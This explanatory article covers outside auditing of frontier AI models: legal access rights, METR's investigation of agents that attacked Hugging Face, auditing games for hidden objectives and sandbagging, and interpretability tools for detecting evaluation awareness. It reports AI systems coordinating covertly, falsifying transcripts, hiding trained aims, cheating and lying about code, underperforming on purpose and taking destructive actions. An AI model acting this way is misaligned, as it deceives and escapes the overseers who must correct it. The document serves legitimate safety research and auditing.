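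Contracts and professional rules address some of the remaining risk. Financial auditors sign confidentiality clauses, follow common standards and face legal limits on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that AI companies may have more to fear from their own employees than from auditors, because rivals regularly try to recruit those employees, who take their knowledge with them.

### What existing platforms cover

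Much of this machinery already exists for open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers run experiments on models too large for their own computers. They use a library called NNsight to write a program that specifies which activations to read or replace, and the project's servers run it. This is de facto white-box access in the sense of Casper and colleagues, whose co-authors include the project's leader, David Bau. But anyone can download the weights of the models it hosts, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, so the service saves users the cost of hardware but doesn't have to keep the weights secret.

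Neuronpedia is a website for exploring sparse autoencoders. A visitor can look up a feature, see its suggested label and the passages that activate it most strongly, and use it to steer a model. Neuronpedia also depends on models with public weights, such as Google's Gemma.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has built tools of both kinds. Its Monitor interface shows which neurons in a small Llama model respond to a conversation, with a written description of each, and lets the user strengthen or suppress them. Its Docent tool uses language models to search the transcripts of AI agents, and works with closed models because it reads only text.

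None of these platforms gives an outsider the activations of a closed frontier model. A developer could install something like NNsight on its own servers, so the obstacles are largely permission and security engineering. Without permission, an auditor can run an open model on the same conversations and read its activations instead, as Henry suggests. This may produce useful leads, but it can't show what the closed model computed.

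Even generous access to closed models has often been limited to text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use their most capable internal models and see raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This is far more access than the public gets. It was probably what METR most needed to assess how agents behave inside these companies, but it would not have allowed anyone to train a probe on the models' activations.

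### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has the most explicit legal power to go further, under Article 92 of its AI Act. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the information a company has provided is not enough to establish whether it complies with the Act, or if the office is investigating systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may then request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing, which can reach 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

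Source code is of little help with a neural network, and "further appropriate technical means" could have led to years of argument. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, settles much of it. The access may include:

- programming interfaces and source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction;
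- every level of access that the company's own employees have, and possibly more.

The list doesn't use the word "activations", but it includes reading and changing the system's state during an interaction, which fairly describes probing and steering. An evaluator with the weights can compute the activations anyway. The Commission can choose from the list, but the access it requests must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. A company could therefore object that the Commission doesn't need weights to check whether a refusal rate is accurate. That objection would be weaker for a claim about a model's unstated suspicion, because the evaluator has to alter activations to check it.

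Two practical provisions are unusually well thought out. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and throughput, and the company may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation. This prevents a company from granting access in theory while making it too slow to use. The Commission can also order the company to switch off logging of its access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A company that could see the test prompts might train the model to pass the tests. But the evaluators then have to keep a careful log of their own, since nobody else will have a record of what they ran.

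The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources; earlier appointments by the Commission; and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, but they could complicate appointments, because many of the people who know how to examine a frontier model's internals learned to do it while working with a developer.

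The safeguards for companies apply more to the experts than to the depth of access. Each expert must declare interests, keep business secrets confidential and maintain adequate information security. A company may submit reasoned observations if it thinks an expert fails the criteria, and the Commission may end the appointment if the expert is no longer independent or fails to maintain security. A company can also ask for more time.

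The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, is less strict. Its appendix on evaluation teams calls for adequate access to the model, including activations and gradients "as appropriate". Under the code, after a model's release, companies should give independent outside evaluators access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought, and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. All three are valuable, especially the last, but an evaluator could have them without being able to read the model's activations. The code therefore leaves companies considerable discretion over when to give access to internals.

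The fear of leaks is a more persuasive industry objection to broad access than Google's 2021 case for input/output auditing. Not every company opposes outside scrutiny, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports mandatory third-party audits. But supporting audits commits a company to giving very little access, since an auditor can produce one using only a chat window.

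### Proposals in the US Congress

American law has nothing comparable yet. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, but only Illinois's requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford also compare three proposals in Congress, which differ over who would get access and when.

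The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations. Under the July version, which its sponsor has since revised, these organisations would have access at any time to a company's unredacted materials, records and assessments, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This strong outside-the-box access would be more useful for checking whether a company softened its test results than for running a steering experiment.

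The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement could matter more for access than any list of rights, because a regulator that can withhold approval is well placed to insist on further experiments.

The SAFE AI Act, outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. This is the most promising of the three designs for interpretability work, which benefits from time on site and conversations with the people who built the model. But evaluators on site could still be limited to black-box access, so the bill would be better if its wording were as specific as the Commission's. Most of its measures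 would take 18 months to come into effect.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill, by contrast, would require third-party evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk but let the evaluators certify themselves, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The Commerce Department could never set standards for them, so it couldn't require a minimum level of access, such as access to activations for any claim about a model's hidden aims. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects auditors under such a law to compete by being cheap and undemanding. If he is right, an auditor who insisted on reading activations would lose clients to one who didn't. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's wording on state laws and suggested that future proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

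### The locked model in the Hugging Face investigation

All these powers depend on the model still being available to examine. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on a hacking benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, coordinated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

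Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They first received about 285 transcripts, and by the end they had about 1,300 with raw chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not directly access data on OpenAI's infrastructure, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times.

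Speed mattered, as the EU regulation's drafters evidently foresaw. OpenAI at first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute with the AI model they used for analysis, and eventually raised the limit to 400 million. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 5 million, asking one question of all 1,300 transcripts would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the original limit and about 16 minutes at the final one.

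But the investigators could not query the model that did most of the damage, a highly persistent internal model that METR calls HPIM. It accounted for 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts in the largest dataset. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident. This wording suggests that OpenAI kept the model rather than deleting it.

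Switching off a model that has just taken part in a break-in is sensible, but it meant that investigators could examine what HPIM had written and done without being able to run experiments on it. For instance, nobody outside could restart an agent from the moment it found the message board, change one sentence of its instructions and see whether it still joined in. METR's agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Investigators would most need the model and its earlier checkpoints for those questions. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. With checkpoints from April to July, an investigator could give each one the same impossible task and find out when the behaviour began.

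The written record was also not fully reliable, because the agents had researched ways to falsify their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified tool results. All the cases METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

Access to HPIM would not necessarily have led anyone to read its activations. According to Henry, neither METR's report nor OpenAI's contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". Henry, who builds probes, regards this as a missed opportunity but concedes that current tools struggle with large models working through long tasks, as was the case here. A probe for cheating might have helped the investigators sort 1,300 very long transcripts, but it is less likely that they could have built and tested one in six days.

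Keeping the weights leaves that option open for later, when the tools may be better. A company doesn't need to store activations, because anyone with the exact weights and the full text of a conversation can compute them again, apart from tiny numerical differences. If a model again has a trillion weights and activations with 8,000 entries, and has 100 layers, each token produces 1.6 megabytes of activations. Storing them for 1,300 transcripts of 5 million tokens each would take about 10 petabytes, some 5,000 times the size of the weights. Recomputing them requires the complete text, however, and many of METR's transcripts had small gaps.

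A company that seals a model after an incident should therefore keep the weights, the checkpoints from the relevant part of training, the agents' instructions and tools, and the software that ran the model. It should also decide in advance who can authorise running the model again in isolation, because investigators can't use an encrypted copy that nobody is allowed to open.

European law may not help with a case like this one. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires providers to keep old checkpoints. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal-only research prototype that the company did not intend to release. If that description is accurate, the Commission could probably demand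 the weights of OpenAI's commercial models but not those of the model behind most of the attack.

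## Investigating a model for hidden aims

Once auditors have access to a model's internals, they still have to decide what to look for. A hidden aim is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour but that the model does not disclose when someone asks about it. Nobody can write a benchmark for an aim they haven't thought of, so red-teamers have to work from clues. A careful investigation has five steps:

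1. Form hypotheses from behaviour. Talk to the model at length, collect the responses that look odd, and ask what single cause could produce several of them.
2. Search the internal readings. Take activations from the odd responses and look for concepts that the task doesn't call for, such as grading in the middle of a recipe.
3. Trace the concept to the training documents, or the words in the prompt, that it came from.
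4. Alter the concept by steering or patching, and see whether the odd behaviour changes with it.
5. Run a behavioural test that could fail. Use the hypothesis to predict what the model will do in a situation nobody has tried, write the prediction down, and then try it.

The behavioural test should come last because everything before it can produce a convincing story that is wrong. Its value depends on how likely the predicted result would be if the hypothesis were false:

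odds after = odds before × P(result | aim) / P(result | no aim)

Suppose the auditors think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a certain aim. They predict a behaviour that a model with the aim would show 80 per cent of the time and a model without it would show 10 per cent of the time. If the model behaves as predicted, the probability that it has the aim rises to 67 per cent. If a model without the aim would instead show the behaviour 70 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to 22 per cent, which hardly justifies running the test.

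### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025) describes a test of such investigations, in which one group of researchers trained a hidden aim into a model and challenged four teams to find it.

The hidden aim concerned reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's responses as part of its training. A reward model learns to imitate human judgement, but it makes mistakes, and a chatbot that exploited them could earn high scores without doing what people want. The trainers invented 52 such mistakes. One was giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. Others were more harmful, such as giving low scores to responses that recommend seeing a doctor.

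The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents, many about a fictitious University of Oxford study, that presented all 52 mistakes as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes and held back the other five. The finished model also exploited mistakes it had never practised. The only link between the 52 behaviours is the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly, so this result is good evidence that it had acquired a general aim and not just 47 separate habits. The test is also a good example of the fifth step, because the model could easily have failed to exploit the held-back mistakes.

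At this stage the model readily admitted that it wanted high scores, so auditors could have discovered this aim quickly by asking. The trainers therefore also trained it never to give the reasons for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

None of the four teams knew how the trainers had made the model. Only three received a representative sample of its training data. The teams' access to the model itself also varied. After a period of open-ended investigation, the organisers gave each team one of the odd behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause.

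The teams started by chatting with the model and listing its many quirks. Some asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Others wrote the start of its answer themselves, as a private scratchpad with a reminder of what not to mention. The model sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models.

Three teams submitted the right answer. They broke through when they found the very small part of the training data that described the mistakes. They could then read off the full list or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed. Anthropic calls this access crucial but warns against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. There were only four teams, and a real model's fault may not have a small set of documents that explains it.

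### From a feature to the answer

The best-performing team found the documents after one researcher had worked with a sparse autoencoder for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One feature was most active on training passages about the biases of reward models, and those passages came from the documents.

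A semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, found the crucial documents as well as the feature search did, without using the model's activations. Anthropic's researchers had at first been astonished by the feature search, because it seemed to extract information the model had learned but would not output. They ran the semantic search with the same prompt to test a simpler explanation. The prompt and the documents both discuss AI systems that misbehave, so the feature search might only have matched texts on the same subject.

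The sparse autoencoder did better when the researchers started from an odd behaviour, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for that recipe returns only other recipes. But the features active while the model wrote it included some about reward-model biases, alongside those about cooking. The researchers turned the bias features on and off and established that they caused the model to add chocolate.

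This comparison suggests that the tool is useful in fewer cases than the 90-minute success implied. It helps when a behaviour and its cause have nothing in common on the surface. That is still important, because auditors usually start with a behaviour and don't know the cause. Anthropic itself concluded that the work could not settle whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice. The tool's training data also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a later experiment in which AI agents replaced the human teams. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target model's own data, but failed with one whose training data lacked the synthetic documents.

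After the game, Anthropic studied eight auditing techniques more systematically, including some that no team had used. In one, the model wrote the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. It had been trained to keep its secret as the assistant, but as the user it sometimes asked a question that pointed to the secret. This technique revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2 per cent of samples, compared with 11.4 per cent when the model continued a third-person passage about "the assistant". For a 95 per cent chance of at least one revealing answer, an auditor would need about 250 samples of the user's side or 25 of the third-person passage. Both techniques take little compute and neither requires activations, so any internal method ought to be compared with them.

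### An open replication

Outsiders could not examine Anthropic's model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained a similar one from Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They released it with its training data in December 2025. They used the same synthetic documents but taught the behaviours by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. They then had Claude devise conversations to extract a confession, and trained the model to resist them. Confessions fell almost to zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

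The two role-playing techniques also stopped working. Writing the user's side of the conversation had originally produced a revealing answer only 1.2 per cent of the time. At that rate, the 100 samples Sheshadri and colleagues took would contain no revealing answer about 30 per cent of the time, so their result hardly conflicts with the original one. The third-person technique should have succeeded about 11 times at its original rate, so its failure is harder to attribute to chance. It seems that more thorough training in concealment can defeat black-box methods that worked on an easier target.

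The researchers then tried a standard sparse autoencoder from Goodfire, trained on the original Llama without the synthetic documents. They summed each feature's activity at the token that opens the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in their preference data, and examined the 20 most active features. One of these, feature 30277, was active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents, so the model had apparently linked the behaviours to their common source.

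That's encouraging, but Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the hidden aim when they searched. In the original Llama, the same feature is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also on text about machine learning. A team that didn't know the aim could easily have dismissed it as a chemistry feature. The researchers didn't run an auditing game and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone find the aim.

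### How natural language autoencoders work

Sparse autoencoders leave the auditor with a list of features to interpret, and a concept without a feature doesn't appear on the list. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, describe an activation in words. They involve three copies of a language model: the target under investigation, a verbaliser that writes descriptions, and a reconstructor that turns descriptions back into activations. Each round of training goes as follows:

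1. Run the target on some text and save the activation h at one token, from a layer in the middle or later part of the model.
2. Insert h into a fixed prompt for the verbaliser, in place of one token. The verbaliser writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give z, and nothing else, to the reconstructor, which computes a rebuilt activation ĥ.
4. Measure the rebuilding error, ‖h − ĥ‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two lists.
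5. Adjust the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h. Adjust the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, so that descriptions with a small error become more likely.

The reconstructor sees only the words, so the error can fall only if the words carry information about the activation. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average rebuilding error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

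Their finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the error is 30 per cent of what a constant guess would give, so the description still misses a good deal of the activation.

This procedure does not reward descriptions for being true, or even for being in English, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became gibberish while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers first train both networks on summaries of the text that produced each activation, and they penalise the verbaliser for changing too much during reinforcement learning. They also tested for a private code by paraphrasing finished descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

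Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries, and its instructions were to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where the text stops. When the verbaliser's descriptions mention thoughts and suspicions, some of that wording may therefore be a style it learned from the summaries. The researchers acknowledge that the summary step introduces unknown biases.

An auditor can also edit a description and use the edited version to steer the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, the description at the end of the first line indicated that the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model along the difference between them. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house"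 became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time and some verses were odd.

### What the descriptions added to the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one case, the model answered in Russian after a prompt that mentioned vodka. The word did not seem to cause the switch, because the descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced the vodka with champagne. Across five transcripts, each with an answer in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well in advance and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

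The model seemed to keep trying to guess the user's native language. The researchers thought this could happen if someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the matching responses in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them. The cause was a clerical error, not a hidden aim, but this is the audit's most persuasive case because the final evidence came from training records, which didn't depend on the tool.

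In another case, an auditor could easily have made a false accusation. Testers asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum using a software tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer and not at the tokens before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict without planning to deceive anyone. The descriptions also suggested that the model had worked out 491 itself before it called the tool. The researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. Features for the model's own answer outweighed those for the tool's.

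Unstated evaluation awareness cannot be checked against records, so the researchers had to rely on weaker evidence. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, one description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model expressed no suspicion in its response. According to Anthropic, descriptions indicated awareness of a test in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, and on 26 per cent of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The figure was below 1 per cent in real conversations that users had agreed to share for training.

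The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, had a language model grade the description of each, and counted the transcript as aware if any description indicated awareness. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. But if one description in 1,200 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 4 per cent of transcripts would count as aware. The rate for ordinary coding work was also about 4 per cent, and both flagged transcripts there were conversations about designing evaluations.

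The corroboration comes mainly from comparisons with more realistic prompts and with steered runs. Steering towards suspicion raised the readings on all six evaluations the researchers tried, and steering away lowered them, even on multiple-choice knowledge tests where the model never mentioned being tested. These comparisons are fairly strong evidence that the readings track something related to suspicion, but they do not show that 26 per cent is the right number.

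The rise in misbehaviour when Anthropic suppressed this suspicion also has more than one possible explanation. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the rise was mainly in cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, with limited effects elsewhere. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Or asking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. thezvi remarks that this should not be so hard to test. The same post notes that the steering reduced stated awareness but did not always have much effect on unstated awareness, which makes the limited effects elsewhere less reassuring.

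### Repeating the game with AI auditors

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents investigate the model from the auditing game. They ran the agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it did not know about the original game. Depending on the run, an agent could talk to the target, search its training data, or use a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. An agent won if it established that the target knew its behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models.

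Without training data, agents with natural language autoencoders won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time. Agents without the autoencoders won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions throughout the response and found one that attributed the behaviour to known biases in reward models. This is progress, because training data had been essential in 2025. The researchers trained the autoencoder on generic text, but it started with some information about the fictitious study because both of its networks began as copies of the target, which had been trained on documents about the study. This advantage is fair, since an auditor of a real model would also start from copies of it, but that requires access to the weights.

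A 12 per cent success rate may be more useful than it sounds, because ten independent runs would have a 72 per cent chance of producing at least one correct report, compared with 26 per cent at a 3 per cent success rate. But the auditor would also have eight or nine wrong reports, some of them probably well argued. Someone would have to steer the model and run new behavioural tests to identify the correct one.

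The descriptions improved the agents' ability to connect an odd behaviour to its cause, but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. When agents could search just the part of the training data that held the synthetic documents, ordinary search worked so well that the descriptions were almost a distraction.

### Internal findings in recent system cards

A system card is the document a company publishes about the testing of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, both put their analyses of the model's internals in a chapter on how reliable the alignment assessment is. Anthropic uses these analyses largely to check its behavioural tests, and it has more reason to do so as models improve. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models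 Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected.

The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains the most informative internal result from the second half of 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and a judge model scored the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. The score was 6 or more on 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

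This measure is more demanding than the one for Opus 4.6, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable. A score between 2 and 5 means the evidence is weak or the awareness is unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 requires readings indicating that the model, in the card's words, "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". If the judge is right, the model's suspicions influenced its behaviour in over two-fifths of the audit.

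The scores don't measure which way the behaviour changed or by how much, and cheema rightly complains that the card offers little or no estimate of either. The model might have refused a harmful request because it suspected a test, or it might have refused anyway and put less effort into explaining why. The judge also inferred the connection from readings, which is weaker evidence than suppressing the suspicion and running the scenario again.

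An outsider produced a rough estimate of the effect within days of the release. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task built to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but the previous version's only from 57 to 53 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result probably applies to both.

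peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose this added line because it had been the most telling one in earlier tests. Being told about a test is also different from suspecting one. Still, a drop of 27 percentage points is large enough to cast doubt on any low rate of cheating measured in a test that Fable 5.2 could recognise. Anthropic could settle the matter by suppressing the suspicion in the 43 per cent of transcripts and reporting how often the model then chose differently.

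Internal readings can also clarify what kind of fault a model has. Anthropic's June card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these were transgressive. If the readings are right, simple ignorance does not explain the actions. But the model was pursuing its users' goals, so this is not evidence of a hidden aim.

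### Where investigators go wrong

Some investigators explain away the first clue. When peralice's team ran its own benchmark on Fable 5.2, the graders flagged only a few cases of cheating, and what the model wrote about them was so convincing that peralice suspected a bug in the graders. Someone discovered that the model had lied only by comparing its code with its description of the code. The code used slightly different numbers from the ones the model had claimed.

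Searches of internal readings can fail because the investigator looks at the wrong layer or the wrong tokens. In the auditing-game model, natural language autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but never the general concept of reward-model bias, which appeared just before the midpoint. On the blackmail test, the descriptions revealed less awareness of a test than the model had openly stated, because 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand usually missed the relevant sentence. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to that sentence showed no such awareness. A tool that misses what is written in the transcript will probably miss unwritten things too, so investigators should always check it on a few transcripts where the model openly states what the tool is meant to find.

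Auditors can rarely generate a description for every token in a transcript. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Covering an agent's transcript of 5 million tokens would require 2.5 billion tokens of description.

The best-documented problem is that descriptions contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from a description also worsened the reconstruction of the activation more than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too noisy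 to determine whether an individual claim was true. These checks all concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Nobody has an equivalent check for claims about what the model was thinking, and the verbaliser, a capable language model, could infer a plausible motive that the activation does not contain.

Investigators tracing a concept to its source can be misled by their assumptions about where faults come from. The AI agents in the repeated game did worse when given all of the training data than when given only the early part that contained the synthetic documents. They seemed to assume that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched the data from those stages when they had it.

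Steering can mislead because an edit may just make the model more likely to output the words it contains. In the couplet experiment, the researchers put "mouse" into the description and "mouse" appeared in the verse, which could happen even if the model had no plan for the edit to disrupt. Their number experiment was better designed, because the edit changed "reward" to "penalty" and the output switched between odd and even numbers.

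That experiment has a different weakness. The researchers could not reproduce the model's preference for even numbers through Anthropic's public API, so an outside auditor with only that access would not have seen the preference.

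## Testing the tools before relying on them

Auditors who know how these tools go wrong can check for those errors before starting an investigation. The table lists six tests, roughly in order of the effort they require. A tool that passes only the first can still be useful, but nobody should claim more for it than that test supports.

| Test | How to run it | What passing permits |
|---|---|---|
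| Prediction | Use the reading to predict cases that played no part in building the tool | Sorting transcripts for people to read, if they resemble the test cases |
| Intervention | Predict how behaviour will change when the reading changes, then steer or patch | Saying that whatever the tool detects influences the behaviour on those prompts |
| Controls | Repeat the work with random directions, shuffled labels or an untrained network | Saying that the result comes from what the model learned and not from the method |
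| Rewording | Change the phrasing but keep the meaning, then do the reverse | Using the reading on people and models that write differently |
| Added value | Compare the tool with the best black-box testing for the same time and money | Spending part of an audit's budget on the tool |
| New models | Have someone else supply models that the tool's builders have never seen | Using the tool on a model whose faults nobody knows yet |

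### Prediction, intervention and controls

Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) contains a good example of a prediction test. AI agents wrote short descriptions of what activates particular neurons, the individual units inside a model's MLPs. Given only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, and a stricter test would use related passages, such as ones about Utah for a neuron that responds to Colorado. More impressively, a model could use the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

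Auditors need to test probes on held-out cases because a linear probe can fit its training examples perfectly without having learned anything real. A probe trained on 3,000 activations, each with 8,000 entries, can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. A perfect score on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe works. Shuffling the labels and training again is a quick way to see how much of a score comes from this effect.

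An intervention test also needs a prediction that could fail. For a circuit, the usual prediction is that the circuit alone will reproduce the model's behaviour. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, point out that this isn't enough, because a circuit can reproduce the behaviour and still include parts that do nothing. With E for the mismatch between the circuit's behaviour and the model's, they add a condition for every component k in the circuit C:

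E(C without k) > E(C)

If removing a component doesn't make the match worse, the component doesn't belong in the explanation.

A steering experiment needs plenty of random directions for comparison. Suppose an experimenter tries n random directions of the same size, and r of them change the behaviour at least as much as the direction under test. The chance of a result this good from a direction with no special meaning is then about

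p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

With 99 random directions and none as good, p is 0.01. With only four, it can't go below 0.2, however dramatic the effect looks.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues ran this kind of control on 16 small models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. They built a direction from the questions that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used to detect sleeper agents almost perfectly, then steered the models along it to try to switch the backdoors off. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but an auditor would rarely know the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues had used different models, so the result doesn't count against their probe as a detector. It suggests that a direction can detect a behaviour very well and still be useless for controlling it.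 The team also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so anyone checking for side effects should read some of those answers.

Controls matter most when a tool searches through many candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a huge number of places without correcting for the number of tests. The same mistake is easy to make with sparse autoencoders. If one has 65,000 features, and each has a 1 per cent chance of looking related to deception by accident, a search will find about 650 features that look related only by chance.

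Méloux and colleagues cite evidence that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An auditor should therefore run the whole procedure, including the labelling, on an untrained copy of the model. If the explanation of the untrained copy is just as convincing, the auditor should give very little weight to the explanation of the real model. Auditors can check reviewers similarly by giving some of them shuffled evidence.

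### A game about deliberate underperformance

A reading can pass all these tests and still depend on how a model phrases things. AISI had this problem in a game about sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do by underperforming on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, and a blue team tried to identify the two that were sandbaggers. One sandbagger, Cedar, had learned to imitate a much smaller model unless its prompt began with a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the description of its tools was indented by the usual four spaces instead of two. The red team also trained harmless oddities into some of the models to confuse the blue team.

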